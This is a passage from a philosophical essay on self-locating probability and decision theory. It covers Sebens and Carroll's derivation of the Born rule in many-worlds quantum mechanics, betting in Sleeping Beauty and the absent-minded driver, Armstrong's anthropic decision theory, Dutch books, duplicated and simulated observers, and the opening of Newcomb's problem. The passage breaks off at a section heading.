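Counting branches conflicts with experiment when the branches have unequal weights. Suppose a measurement produces exactly two branches, "down" with weight 1/3 and "up" with weight 2/3. Someone who counts branches gives each result a probability of 1/2. If an experimenter repeats the measurement 900 times, most of the resulting branches contain about 450 ups, so by counting she should expect about 450. By weight she should expect about 600, which is what laboratories find. If counting were the right rule, experiments would already have refuted the many-worlds interpretation.

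Defenders of the many-worlds interpretation usually reply that nobody can count branches. Decoherence is gradual, and the number of branches depends on how different two parts must be to count as separate. *Against Many Worlds* (2026) notes that even the interpretation's advocates accept this. But Sebens and Carroll point out that a rule can be hard to apply in messy cases and still be right in simple ones. They therefore look for a reason to reject counting even where it is possible.

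### The derivation by Sebens and Carroll

Suppose Alice measures a particle. With any realistic instrument, the branches separate in less than 10⁻²⁰ seconds, while a thought takes tens of milliseconds. So for a short time, the Alice on each branch hasn't yet registered the result. Even if she knew the state of the entire universe, she would not know which branch she was on, much as Lewis's gods did not know which mountain they were on. Following the physicist Lev Vaidman, Sebens and Carroll take the probabilities to be her credences about which branch she is on. She has no time to form them, but she can work out afterwards what they should have been.

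They then propose the Epistemic Separability Principle, under which your credence in being one of several observers with the same experiences should not depend on what happens elsewhere, as long as no further copies of you appear there. For instance, Dr Evil can ignore events on Neptune unless someone there is making another copy of him. In the quantum version, Alice's credence about what a display shows should depend only on the combined state of Alice and that display. Physicists describe this state with a reduced density matrix, which here amounts to a list of the possible readings and their weights.

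Now suppose the particle has weight 2/3 for "up" and 1/3 for "down". Besides the spin display, the laboratory has a display that shows a red card suit and another that shows a black one, and Alice has looked at none of them. The wiring divides the "up" branch into two equal parts, so there are three branches of weight 1/3. Sebens and Carroll compare two ways of wiring the displays:

| Branch | Spin display | Red-suit display | Black-suit display |
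|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring 1, branch a | up | diamond | club |
| Wiring 1, branch b | up | heart | spade |
| Wiring 1, branch c | down | heart | club |
| Wiring 2, branch d | up | heart | club |
| Wiring 2, branch e | up | heart | club |
| Wiring 2, branch f | down | diamond | spade |

Branches d and e differ in some other detail of the surroundings. The argument compares the displays one at a time:

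- The spin display shows "down" with weight 1/3 under both wirings. By the principle, Alice's credence in "down" must be the same under both, so c is as probable under wiring 1 as f is under wiring 2.
- The red-suit display shows a diamond with weight 1/3 under both wirings, so a is also as probable as f.
- The black-suit display shows a spade with weight 1/3 under both wirings, so b is as probable as f too.

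Branches a, b and c therefore each have probability 1/3. Two of them contain "up", so Alice's credence in "up" should be 2/3. By the same principle, it should still be 2/3 without the card displays, because they don't affect the state of Alice and the spin display.

The method works for any weights that are fractions, and for all other weights too if small changes in weight make only small changes in credence. The parts must have equal weight. If the wiring had divided "up" into parts of 1/2 and 1/6, the readings would not have matched. In a sense, Sebens and Carroll count branches, but only after dividing them into parts of equal weight.

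Sebens and Carroll's main example has the same structure as A, B1 and B2. A measurement gives "down" and "up" a weight of 1/2 each, and a second device then measures another particle only if the result was "up". This produces three branches, with weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If Alice counts branches, her credence in "down" falls from 1/2 to 1/3 when the second device makes its measurement, although nothing has happened to her or to the display she is wondering about. They reject branch counting for this reason.

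One could make the same complaint about counting the three women. Sebens and Carroll avoid the problem by restricting their principle to changes that create no further copies elsewhere. Without the restriction, A and B would each have to keep a credence of 1/2 when B2 appeared, leaving none for B2. In the quantum example, the two "up" branches can share the credence that the single "up" branch had. Sebens and Carroll admit that this does not fully justify treating the cases differently, since the second measurement also increases the number of Alices. They call their derivation provisional.

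### Is Alice uncertain about anything?

The physicist Adrian Kent doubts that there are two Alices before she looks. In *Does it Make Sense to Speak of Self-Locating Uncertainty* (2014), he points out that a physicist can write the state at that moment with one Alice or with two, and that the two expressions are equal, just as 3 × (4 + 5) equals 3 × 4 + 3 × 5. If there is only one Alice, she has not yet interacted with the particle or the display, and there is no branch for her to be uncertain about.

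In the final version of their paper, Sebens and Carroll grant that both readings are possible but assume that the whole world splits whenever any part of it does. Otherwise, whether something has split would depend on how one divided the universe into parts. On their assumption, people on Earth are almost certainly splitting all the time because of events in the Andromeda galaxy. Kent asks when such a split reaches them. If it happens at once, one has to specify by whose clock, since relativity gives distant events no single order in time. If it spreads at the speed of light, the theory needs to explain what spreads. Branches may also merge again, as when an outsider reverses a measurement in some versions of the Wigner's friend thought experiment.

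Sebens and Carroll accept that the number of Alices may depend on the frame of reference, but say that the probabilities do not. This defends the calculation, but not the claim that Alice is ignorant of something. Lewis's example has two gods however anyone describes it, but if the number of Alices depends on the description, it is hard to say what fact she is missing.

The assumption of global splitting may cause a further problem, because the derivation needs the local state of the observer and the display to contain the weights. In *Global Branching and Everettian Probability*, Gao (2025) considers two distant observers who share a pair of entangled particles. If everything splits at once, the distant observer has a definite local state in each branch, without the amplitudes that the Born rule needs. In another paper, Gao (2025) argues that if the local state keeps its weights, the observer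 still spans all the branches, so no one is on a single branch and uncertain which it is. Sebens and Carroll say that one must keep the weights when describing each branch, but to answer Gao they would have to explain how the observer's state can contain the weights once she has split.

Critics also charge that the reasoning is circular. Decoherence never separates branches perfectly, and physicists ignore the small terms that still connect them. The critics ask why a small term should be unimportant before anyone has shown that weights are related to probability. Sebens and Carroll treat this as a question about how worlds arise, and assume that it has an answer. Steeger and Read try to provide one by asking when branches count as isolated. They claim that this avoids the circularity and removes the main disagreements between the rival derivations.

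### Is the principle independent of the Born rule?

Dawid and Friederich (2019), in *Epistemic separability and Everettian branches*, accept that the general principle is plausible in itself but deny that the quantum version is a special case of it. In their view, only the success of quantum mechanics, including the Born rule, can justify the quantum version. If so, a derivation of the Born rule cannot rely on the quantum version as an independent rule of reasoning.

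This objection seems right. The general principle is attractive because events on Neptune don't change who Dr Evil might be. But if the whole world splits whenever any part does, a measurement elsewhere changes which observers Alice might be. To ignore that change, she needs a reason to think that the new branches divide an existing share of credence instead of each getting a new one. Weights do divide this way, but the dispute is about whether credences should follow weights. Someone who agrees with Adlam that all divisions of credence within one world are equally rational will reject even the general principle.

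McQueen and Vaidman (*In Defence of the Self-Location Uncertainty Account of Probability*, 2019) explicitly postulate a link between weight and credence. They say that the probability of finding yourself in a world with certain results is that world's squared amplitude. They also offer a proof, which assumes the mathematics of quantum mechanics and principles of symmetry and locality. A proof with a similar structure yields the Born rule in collapse theories, where only one result occurs. A critic who accepts these principles there must explain why they fail when every result occurs. But the comparison cannot answer Kent's objection, because in a collapse theory it is clear what the observer doesn't know.

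*The Born Rule as the Unique Refinement-Stable Induced Weight* (2026) argues that only the Born weights, which are squared amplitudes, remain consistent when one divides records of a result more finely. It presents this result as prior to any question about self-location. The result would explain why a physicist who wants weights should choose these, but an observer still needs a reason to use them as credences. *Against Many Worlds* similarly argues that fractions of branches are not probabilities until someone says what they are probabilities of.

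*Does Probability Require a Single History?* (2026) treats the Born rule's probabilities as probabilities of which record will be local to a future observer. It adds the Born rule as a law instead of deriving it from the other laws, and notes that collapse theories also have to postulate their probabilities. This approach gives up on explaining the Born rule through many-worlds physics, but it is easier to defend than a proof whose main premise already favours weighting branches over counting them. It still assumes that an observer with several successors can sensibly ask which record will be hers.

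### Betting before the split

Before the measurement, Alice knows that she will have successors who see each result, so she may have nothing to be uncertain about. But she still has to decide which bets to accept. The physicist David Deutsch and the philosopher David Wallace base their derivation on such decisions. In *Decisions, Decisions*, Price (2008) describes the derivation and then argues against it.

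The statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms chooses as if she had definite probabilities and maximised expected value. Deutsch replaced Savage's possible states of the world with branches, and Savage's consequences with what happens to the agent's copy on each branch. Under suitable axioms, a rational agent treats branch weights as if they were probabilities.

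An important assumption in the early versions is Equivalence, which says that two bets are equally good if, for each reward, the branches that receive it have the same total weight under both bets. In the example where "up" has weight 2/3 and "down" has weight 1/3, dividing "up" into two branches of weight 1/3 does not change the value of a prize that both of them receive. A given prize is worth the same on any one of the three equal branches. If the values of prizes on different branches add, a prize on "up" is therefore worth twice as much as the same prize on "down".

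Sebens and Carroll object that Equivalence assumes what someone who counts branches would deny, since she cares how many branches receive the prize. Wallace later argued from different axioms that counting branches is irrational, but Sebens and Carroll note that a branch counter could reject several of those axioms too.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves, who proposed the caring measure, accepts that Alice is certain of everything that will happen. On Greaves's account, a successor on a branch of weight 2/3 matters twice as much to Alice as one on a branch of weight 1/3. Price prefers this to saying that Alice is uncertain, but asks why rationality should require Alice to care in these proportions.

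In Price's example, a shark has bitten off his right leg at Bondi Beach. Surgeons can replace it, but only by copying his whole body and taking a leg from the copy, who will wake up legless in another ward. Price would be much less willing to agree to this than to an ordinary operation with a small risk to himself. Hearing that the other ward was on a branch of very low weight would not reassure him.

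Someone deciding whether to have the ordinary operation can largely ignore the patient who might wake up legless, because they are confident that no such patient will exist. On the many-worlds interpretation that patient does exist and is in real pain, however small the weight of his branch. Price argues that Alice is therefore choosing how to treat a group of people, and that a weighted sum is only one way to make that choice. She might refuse to let any successor fall below a certain level for the sake of small gains to others. She might also care about equality, as a parent might prefer to leave $1,000 to each of seven children rather than $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh.

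Greaves replied that Alice's case differs from distributing goods to a group because all the recipients are Alice. Price answered that decision theory has never required people to care most about their own future selves. Someone on her deathbed can make a rational choice about a future she won't see. A rule that maximises the weighted sum is itself a preference between whole universes, and rationality constrains how people pursue their preferences, not which ones they have.

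Price also doesn't need to count branches, which would be open to the usual objection. Alice could take every result that occurs into account without giving it a numerical weight. This policy would often leave her unsure what to do, but that doesn't make it irrational.

Whether a bet is good can depend on whose money Alice cares about. In Sebens and Carroll's example with the second device, she can pay $20 for a ticket that pays $50 if the first result is "down". After the first measurement, each of her two successors gives "down" a probability of 1/2, so the bet has an expected gain of $5. After the second measurement, the expected gain is still $5 for each of the three successors, if she follows the weights and cares only about her own money. But if the successors care about the average wealth of them all, the second measurement turns the bet from good to bad. The average is a gain of $5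 when there are two successors and a loss of about $3.33 when there are three, because one has gained $30 and the other two have each lost $20.

Price is right that rationality alone does not forbid them to care about the average. His objection is weaker against the idea that weights guide belief. Suppose Alice thinks it equally likely that "up" has weight 9/10 or 1/10, and then sees "up". If her credences follow the weights, standard updating raises her credence that the weight is 9/10 from 1/2 to 9/10. Physicists need such inferences to test quantum mechanics, and it is less clear how a measure of concern could support them. Sebens and Carroll therefore treat the credences as more urgent than the bets. They say that if the evidence supported many-worlds physics but the theory recommended different choices, we should change how we make decisions.

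### Copies without branch weight

When technicians copy B, B1 and B2 each have a complete body rather than half of one, and a program copied to a second computer is also complete. Sebens and Carroll accept equal credence for such copies. They strengthen their principle so that each candidate's place and time don't matter either. Swapping Dr Evil's laboratory with its exact replica would change nothing in the universe, so under this principle he must give equal credence to being in each.

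Their rule for cases that mix copying and measurement gives each observer a credence proportional to the weight of her branch. Two observers on the same branch each get its full weight, and dividing each observer's weight by the total makes the credences sum to 1. Two quantum versions of Sleeping Beauty show the difference. In both, the researchers measure a particle with equal weights for "up" and "down". If the result is "down", they wake Beauty only on Monday.

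Suppose experimenters measure a particle and wake Sleeping Beauty once if the result is "down" and on both Monday and Tuesday if it is "up", erasing her memory in between. All three wakings have weight 1/2, so each gets a credence of 1/3 and "up" gets 2/3, as a thirder would say. But suppose that on "up" they instead measure another particle to decide whether to wake her on Monday or on Tuesday. There are then three branches with one waking each. The "down" branch has weight 1/2 and the other two have weight 1/4 each, so "up" gets a credence of 1/2.

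A, B1 and B2 are all on the same branch, so this rule gives them 1/3 each. Weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 would apply if measurements had put them on separate branches with those weights. Likewise, an operator who copies a running program creates another candidate with the full weight of the branch, whatever order she makes the copies in. One could replace branch weight with something else, such as the energy that Turchin and colleagues proposed, but no observed frequencies support it in the way that quantum experiments support the Born rule.

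Repeating the copying wouldn't provide that support either. Suppose the technicians put all three women through the procedure again, then all nine, and so on, telling everyone after each round which role she had. After many rounds, most of the women would have been A about a third of the time. That seems to support counting, but a defender of descent would reply that this majority has only a tiny share of the total weight.

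Greaves's idea applies more easily to copied people, because what someone cares about need not correspond to anything physical. Suppose the woman has $1,200 to leave to her three successors. She can give them $400 each, or she can divide the money by descent, giving A $600 and the other two $300 each. Neither choice requires a mistaken belief about who she will be. If the technicians kept copying B until there were a hundred copies, equal shares would leave A with about $12, while division by descent would still give her $600. Price's objection applies here too, and there is not even a physical weight that could justify one division over the other.

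## Choosing an action when indistinguishable observers choose alike

Suppose that each time the researchers wake Sleeping Beauty, they offer to sell her a ticket for £x that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Armstrong uses this bet to show that how much Beauty should pay depends on more than her credence in tails. It also depends on whether she takes into account that she will make the same choice at any other waking, and on whether she cares about the money she wins or loses then.

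Take first a Beauty who cares about all the money equally, because it goes into one bank account. On Sunday she can work out what she wants her later selves to do. On heads she will buy one ticket and lose x. On tails she will buy two and gain 2(1 − x). The ex ante value of buying, meaning its value judged from before the experiment, is

1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 1.5x.

This is positive if x is below 2/3, so she should buy at any price up to about 67p.

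When she wakes, she has to combine her credence with a decision theory. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she chooses the act with the best expected effects. Buying a ticket today doesn't cause her to buy one on the other day, so she counts only today's ticket. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she chooses the act she would be most glad to learn she had done. If she buys today, she can be nearly certain that she also buys on any other waking, so she counts two tickets on tails.

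| Theory and credence | Expected gain from buying | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with thirding | 2/3 × (1 − x) − 1/3 × x = 2/3 − x | 2/3 |
| EDT with halfing | 1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1 − 1.5x | 2/3 |
| CDT with halfing | 1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1/2 − x | 1/2 |
| EDT with thirding | 2/3 × 2(1 − x) − 1/3 × x = 4/3 − 5x/3 | 4/5 |

Two of the combinations agree with Sunday's price because they count the second tails waking exactly once. The causal thirder gives tails more credence, and the evidential halfer doubles the stakes. The causal halfer ignores the second waking, so she turns down a 60p ticket that would have earned her 10p on average. The evidential thirder does both, so she counts the second waking twice. At a price of 75p she expects to gain about 8p, but the ex ante value is 1 − 1.125, an average loss of 12.5p per experiment.

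Beauty could also skip the credences and choose a policy, which is a rule that determines what every observer with the same evidence does. She works out which policy has the highest ex ante value, either on Sunday or when she wakes, and follows it.

Beauty's Sunday plan can still match her bets at each waking when her winnings multiply instead of adding. Suppose she stakes a fixed fraction of her wealth at each waking and wants her wealth to grow as fast as possible, an aim known as the Kelly criterion. On tails her wealth is multiplied twice, which doubles the logarithm of its growth, so she again buys the bet when its price is below 2/3. *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) concludes that with this aim she bets consistently before and during the experiment.

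### The absent-minded driver

Beauty's choices don't affect how often she wakes. The problem is harder when a person's choices affect how many times they face the decision. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gives an example. A man in a bar is planning his drive home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area, which is worth 0 to him. The second leads home, which is worth 4. If he passes both, he has to spend the night in a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

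If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He does better by choosing at random. If he continues with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

Tossing a coin is worth 1.25. The best policy is to continue with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3.

Now he is on the road and sees an exit. Under this policy he reaches the second exit two thirds as often as the first, so it seems natural to give 3/5 to being at the first and 2/5 to being at the second. He considers switching to a new probability q, for this exit and any later one. With his present credences, this is worth

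3/5 × (4q − 3q²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3q),

which is highest when q is 1/3. He knew in the bar that he would reach an exit, and he still wants the same things, yet he now wants to continue half as often as he planned. If he makes this change at the first exit, the whole drive is worth only 1. The change also undermines the credences behind it, since a driver who continues with probability 1/3 should give 3/4 to being at the first exit. The only probability he would never want to revise in this way is 4/9, which is worth about 1.19.

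Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that there is no paradox. In their view the driver decides only what to do at the exit where he is. He has to take his action at the other exit as given, although he knows that the same reasoning applies there. Suppose he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit. If he exits now, he can expect 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. If he continues now, he can expect

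3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5.

The two are equal, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. Aumann, Hart and Perry showed that any policy that is best at the planning stage also passes their test at the action stage.

This is CDT with thirding, because the driver's 3/5 comes from counting exits as a thirder counts wakings. A halfer would give each whole journey its ordinary probability and divide that equally among the exits on it. The four combinations then turn out much as they did for Beauty:

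| Theory and credence | Probability of continuing | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with thirding | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| EDT with halfing | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| CDT with halfing | 0.74 | 1.32 |
| EDT with thirding | 0.53 | 1.28 |

The evidential thirder assumes that whatever p he chooses will apply at both exits, and adjusts his credences to match. A commenter on Wei Dai's blog post, also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, derived the 0.53 and pointed out the error. A journey that passes both exits involves two decisions but yields only one payoff, which the calculation counts twice.

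Piccione and Rubinstein answered their critics in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997). They agreed that the assumptions of Aumann and colleagues remove the conflict but denied that these were the only reasonable ones. They argued that a driver who changes his mind at one exit could reasonably treat this as evidence about what he will do at another that looks exactly the same. They also saw no reason why a rational driver must be able to choose at random. If he can't, his best plan is to continue. Under that plan, when he sees an exit he gives probability 1/2 to each location, so exiting looks worth 2 and continuing only 1. But if his plan were to exit, he would know that he was at the first exit and would want to continue. Neither plan therefore passes the test of Aumann and colleagues.

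Wei Dai lists this as a drawback of the test and asks why the driver doesn't just remember or recompute the best plan and carry it out. Doing that seems right. Piccione and Rubinstein also call commitment to the best ex ante plan the normative rule, though they regard the conflict between the two ways of reasoning as unresolved.

However, a person can sensibly accept a bet mid-journey that he would have refused at the start. *The Forgetful Passenger*, also by Aumann, Hart and Perry, puts an equally forgetful passenger in a car that has a 1/2 chance of continuing at each exit. At every exit he may pay $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both. At the start, the car has a 1/4 chance of passing both, so a single ticket is worth only $25. But if he buys at every exit, he loses $30 half the time, loses $60 a quarter of the time and gains $140 a quarter of the time, for an average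 gain of $5. He comes out ahead because he buys more tickets on the journeys that go further.

The same equivalence helps in games with several players. In *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025), a person who receives offers loses track of how long the bargaining has lasted. The policy that is best for her when judged at the start is also best when each offer arrives, so one can solve the game without working out what she believes about how much time has passed.

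### Anthropic decision theory

In the examples so far, all the winnings have gone to one person. Armstrong's anthropic decision theory also covers observers who don't value one another's winnings. It uses only the ordinary probabilities of worlds, the observers' preferences, and how their decisions depend on each other. It rests on three principles.

The rule that let Beauty commit her later selves on Sunday, anthropic diachronic consistency, doesn't on its own cover people who have no earlier self. In the incubator case, for example, a machine tosses a coin and creates one woman on heads or two identical women on tails. Armstrong therefore adds the principle of irrelevant outside details, which holds that if two problems involve the same agents, choices, consequences and probabilities, the agents should decide alike, whatever the history of the problem. The women from the incubator should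 then do what a shared earlier self would have wanted. To support the principle, Armstrong supposes that Beauty has forgotten everything before Monday and argues that she shouldn't pay to get those memories back for the sake of her decision.

Under the principle of irrelevant inside details, agents should also decide alike in two situations that offer the same combinations of linked decisions, with the same payoffs for each agent. Only selfish agents need this principle. A causal decision theorist could object that it tacitly assumes evidential decision theory (EDT), since an agent doesn't cause her twin's choice. Armstrong answers that selfish agents would all benefit if everyone followed the principle, so they can treat it as a deal.

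To apply the principles, we use the names Sleeping Beauty and Snow White for the two women the incubator might create. It creates one of them at random if the coin lands heads and both if it lands tails. Each woman it creates can buy the ticket described earlier. The table shows how Sleeping Beauty values the results if everyone buys.

| World | Ordinary probability | Total | Average | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
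|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Sleeping Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2 − 2x | 1 − x | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Expected value | | 1 − 1.5x | 1/2 − x | 1/2 − 0.75x | 1/2 − x |
| Highest price | | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Someone who cares about everyone's total winnings bets like a thirder, as does someone who cares only about a cause that receives all the winnings. Someone who cares about average winnings bets like a halfer. Physically selfish and psychologically selfish agents each value only their own winnings on tails, but they differ about heads. A physically selfish agent cares about one particular body, so Sleeping Beauty assigns a value of 0 to a world where the machine creates only Snow White. A psychologically selfish agent cares about whichever woman exists on heads, because that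 woman's mind is identical to hers.

Armstrong observes that averaging depends on who is included, just as SSA depends on its reference class. If Beauty also averages over people outside the experiment, the most she will pay rises from 1/2 to 4/7 with one outsider and approaches 2/3 as the number of outsiders grows.

These results require the observers to be identical. To cover people who differ, Armstrong defines a linking as a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents can reach. A linking is self-confirming if believing it leads both agents to decisions that make it true. Identical twins who believe they will choose alike do so, because they reason identically. They would also choose alike if they believed they would choose differently, so only the first linking is self-confirming. An agent who follows anthropic decision theory adopts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would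 do the same, then maximises expected utility given that linking.

For example, suppose both women give their winnings to the same cause, but each has a 50% chance of valuing a ticket at 5p more than its face value. They can still rely on each other to buy below 2/3 and to refuse above 2/3 plus 5p. Between those prices they can't assume they will agree, because a woman with the extra 5p would want to buy and one without it wouldn't. Armstrong leaves open how agents with different interests should divide what they gain by cooperating, which may require negotiation.

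Armstrong also applies the theory to the presumptuous philosopher. If there is one such philosopher in the small universe and a trillion trillion in the large one, a philosopher who wants to maximise their total winnings should accept odds of a trillion trillion to one on the large universe, because every philosopher there would win. A selfish philosopher should bet at even odds. Armstrong treats the doomsday argument as a choice between two coupons. One pays £1 if humanity avoids an early end, and the other pays £1 on an unrelated event with the same probability. Someone who cares about average welfare prefers the second, because it may pay out in a smaller population, where £1 raises the average more. This preference is not a reason to expect an early end. If the probability is 1/2 and the population is either 200 billion or 200 trillion, the second coupon is worth about 500 times as much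 to that person.

This explains the bets well. It is less satisfying for someone who has nothing to bet on and wants to know whether the universe is large. Armstrong thinks probability is the wrong tool for that question, but a physicist who asks how strongly an instrument reading supports a theory still needs an answer that doesn't depend on whether she is selfish.

### Decisions that interact

The payoffs from Beauty's tickets add up, because the value of a ticket on Monday doesn't depend on what she does on Tuesday. The usual method is to calculate a value for each place you might be and weight it by your credence in being there. Wei Dai has argued that this method fails when payoffs don't add up as Beauty's do.

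In Wei Dai's example, someone copies you in your sleep, and both of you wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives you vaccine A, button B gives you vaccine B, and button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the duplicate. You want at least one of you to get a vaccine that works. If exactly one vaccine works and you don't know which, you succeed half the time if you both press A or both press B, and always if you both press C.

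You can't find this answer by asking how good it is for you to receive vaccine A, because that depends on what the other person receives. If you instead describe the result for both people, you no longer need a credence in being the original. Wei Dai takes this to show that such credences have no clear meaning until a decision theory gives them one.

A critic replied that game theory already covers the case. He restated it with two players in different rooms, each with buttons marked "1", "2" and "my room number", who both receive $100 if they press different numbers. Game theory assigns payoffs to combinations of actions, so it can handle the interaction between the players. Wei Dai accepted this but pointed out that the game theorist doesn't use the probability of being in a particular room either.

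The critic is right that ordinary theory can handle this case. But the usual test in game theory, that no player can gain by changing only her own action, isn't enough to find the best answer. Suppose each player tosses a coin to choose between "1" and "2". Whatever one player does, she has a 1/2 chance of matching the other, so neither can gain by changing alone. Each expects $50, when each could have had $100. If they choose a policy for both rooms at once, they will see that they should press "my room number".

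CDT with thirding has the same weakness. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) reports that every game with imperfect recall has at least one equilibrium under CDT, but an equilibrium need not be the best policy. The weakness disappears in additive problems, where payoffs add. Conitzer's *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) shows that in these problems a causal thirder always maximises her overall expected payout, while a causal halfer sometimes doesn't. The paper starts from a more complicated game, designed by the philosopher Shaw, in which halfers supposedly do better than thirders. Success in additive bets is therefore weak evidence that 1/3 is the right credence.

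### Dutch books

A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone would accept one at a time but that together lose her money whatever happens. Hitchcock (2004), in *Beauty and the Bets*, used one to argue for 1/3. On Sunday a bookmaker sells Beauty, for 15, a bet that pays 30 on tails. At each waking he sells her, for 10, a bet that pays 20 on heads. A causal halfer considers every bet fair. If the coin lands heads, she loses 15 and wins 10, and if it lands tails, she wins 15 and loses 10 twice. Either way she loses 5 overall.

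A bookmaker can also beat a thirder by selling her a bet on heads on Sunday and a bet on tails on Monday only. But he has to know that it is Monday, and if Beauty understood his plan, she could infer the day from his offer. Hitchcock's bookmaker doesn't need to know anything Beauty doesn't, so he could sleep when she does and take the same drug.

An evidential halfer refuses the waking bet because she expects to gain 10 on heads but lose 20 on tails. In 2010 the philosopher Rachael Briggs proved that evidential halfers and causal thirders are both immune to Dutch books. Let P(w) be the ordinary probability of a world, n the number of wakings in it, and g the gain from one bet there. The evidential halfer multiplies the gain by n and the causal thirder multiplies the probability by n, so both accept a bet if the sum of P(w) × n × g over all worlds is positive. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many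 Worlds* (2026) uses this result to defend halfing, and argues that CDT doesn't suit the problem.

Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, noticed that the proof assumes Beauty has the same information at every waking. He therefore changed the experiment so that she wakes on both days, in rooms of different colours. One coin makes Monday's room white or black. Another makes Tuesday's room either grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. The bookmaker offers two bets:

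- On Sunday, a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if Tuesday's room is grey.
- At each waking in a white or black room, a bet that costs 24 and pays 33 if Tuesday's room is the opposite colour.

If Beauty accepts every bet, she loses 2 whatever happens. If Tuesday's room is grey, she gains 22 and loses 24. Otherwise she loses 20 and gains 9 twice.

Suppose she wakes in a white room. Three equally likely possibilities remain: it is Monday and tomorrow's room is grey, it is Monday and tomorrow's is black, or it is Tuesday and yesterday's was black. Halfers and thirders agree on this, because each world contains at most one white waking. The probability that the second coin landed "opposite" is therefore 2/3. A causal decision theorist expects the bet to pay 22, which is less than its price of 24, so she refuses. An evidential decision theorist reasons that if she accepts here, she also accepts in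 the black room. Her expected gain is then 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4, so she accepts.

She mistakenly counts the bets she would make in black rooms only in worlds that also contain a white room, so she leaves out the world with a black room on Monday and a grey one on Tuesday, where the bet loses. She could avoid this by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer finds that unreasonable, like seeing Kim treat someone on her left kindly and concluding nothing about how she treats people on her right.

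A Beauty who chooses a policy on Sunday avoids the trap, because she can see that accepting the waking bets would lose 24 half the time and gain 18 half the time, an average loss of 3. She would refuse them, and would still refuse after seeing the colour of the room. The example is therefore a strong objection to using EDT to choose after looking, but not to taking linked choices into account.

All these arguments also assume that the observers' winnings should be added together. In Hitchcock's Dutch book, if the coin lands tails, Beauty is 5 ahead after Monday and falls behind only if she counts Tuesday's loss as hers. Conitzer gives a version with two women, one for white rooms and one for black, who share an account and want to maximise it. If each cared only about money in her own account, she would count a gain of 9 instead of 18, calculate 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2, and refuse the bet.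 Armstrong therefore denies that Dutch books can decide between SSA and SIA. They show which bets suit people who pool their money, but others may have good reason to bet differently.

### Can you improve your odds by making copies?

If your choice is evidence about which observer you are, you may seem able to improve your own position by creating more observers. In an online debate about the simulation argument, one participant claimed that people can make it more likely that they have been simulated all along by supporting simulations of the past. He argued that the originals and their simulated versions can't tell which they are, and that they will make the same choice when the decision is this large. His opponent replied that each person already is or isn't simulated, and that nothing anyone does can change that. The opponent also doubted that the originals would decide as their imperfect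 reconstructions do.

Suppose a scientist in a white room knows that if she is unsimulated, she is dying. She can press a button that causes her a day of pain. If she is unsimulated, pressing it also creates 99 simulated scientists who have exactly the same experiences, including the choice about the button, and then live long and healthy lives. If she is simulated, pressing it causes only the pain. She and the simulated scientists all make the same choice.

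EDT favours pressing the button, because if she presses it she can be 99% confident that she will live, and if she doesn't she can conclude that she is the original and will die. Under CDT she should not press it, because a simulated scientist will recover anyway, the original will die anyway, and pressing hurts them both.

If everyone's policy is not to press the button, only the original exists, and she dies. If everyone's policy is to press, she still dies, after a day of pain, and 99 others live. She may still have a reason to press if she thinks it good that the others exist or regards them as a way for her to survive, but she would be wrong to think that pressing could turn her into one of them. The doubt about imperfect reconstructions also matters, because the 99% figure depends on the simulated scientists sharing her evidence, and if they differ from her, the link between their choices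 and hers may be weak.

Copying can also make a danger look smaller without reducing the harm. Dr Evil protected himself with 300 brains in vats that would be tortured if they surrendered. Suppose instead that the brains are safe whether or not they surrender. Each of the 302 candidates then has only a 1 in 302 chance of being the duplicate in the laboratory, so a selfish candidate has little reason to surrender. But if they all refuse, the Philosophy Defense Force will still torture the duplicate. A candidate who cares equally about all of them therefore has as much reason to surrender as before the brains existed.

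## Deciding when you may be someone's prediction or simulation

A woman sits in front of two boxes. The clear one contains $1,000, and the opaque one contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take the opaque box alone or take both. A highly accurate predictor has already predicted her choice, and he put the million in the opaque box only if he expected her to take that box alone. She knows all this, but not what he predicted.

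This is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) restates his two opposing arguments. One argument is that if she takes only the opaque box, the predictor almost certainly expected it, so she will get the million, whereas if she takes both, he almost certainly expected that, so she will get $1,000. The other is that the million is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and either way she ends up $1,000 richer by taking both.

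EDT recommends taking one box, in line with the first argument, and CDT recommends taking both, in line with the second. Taking one box is the better policy to adopt before the prediction is made, so a causal reasoner can expect to leave with far less money than an evidential one. She might still have a causal reason to take one box if she could be part of the prediction.

### The chooser inside the prediction

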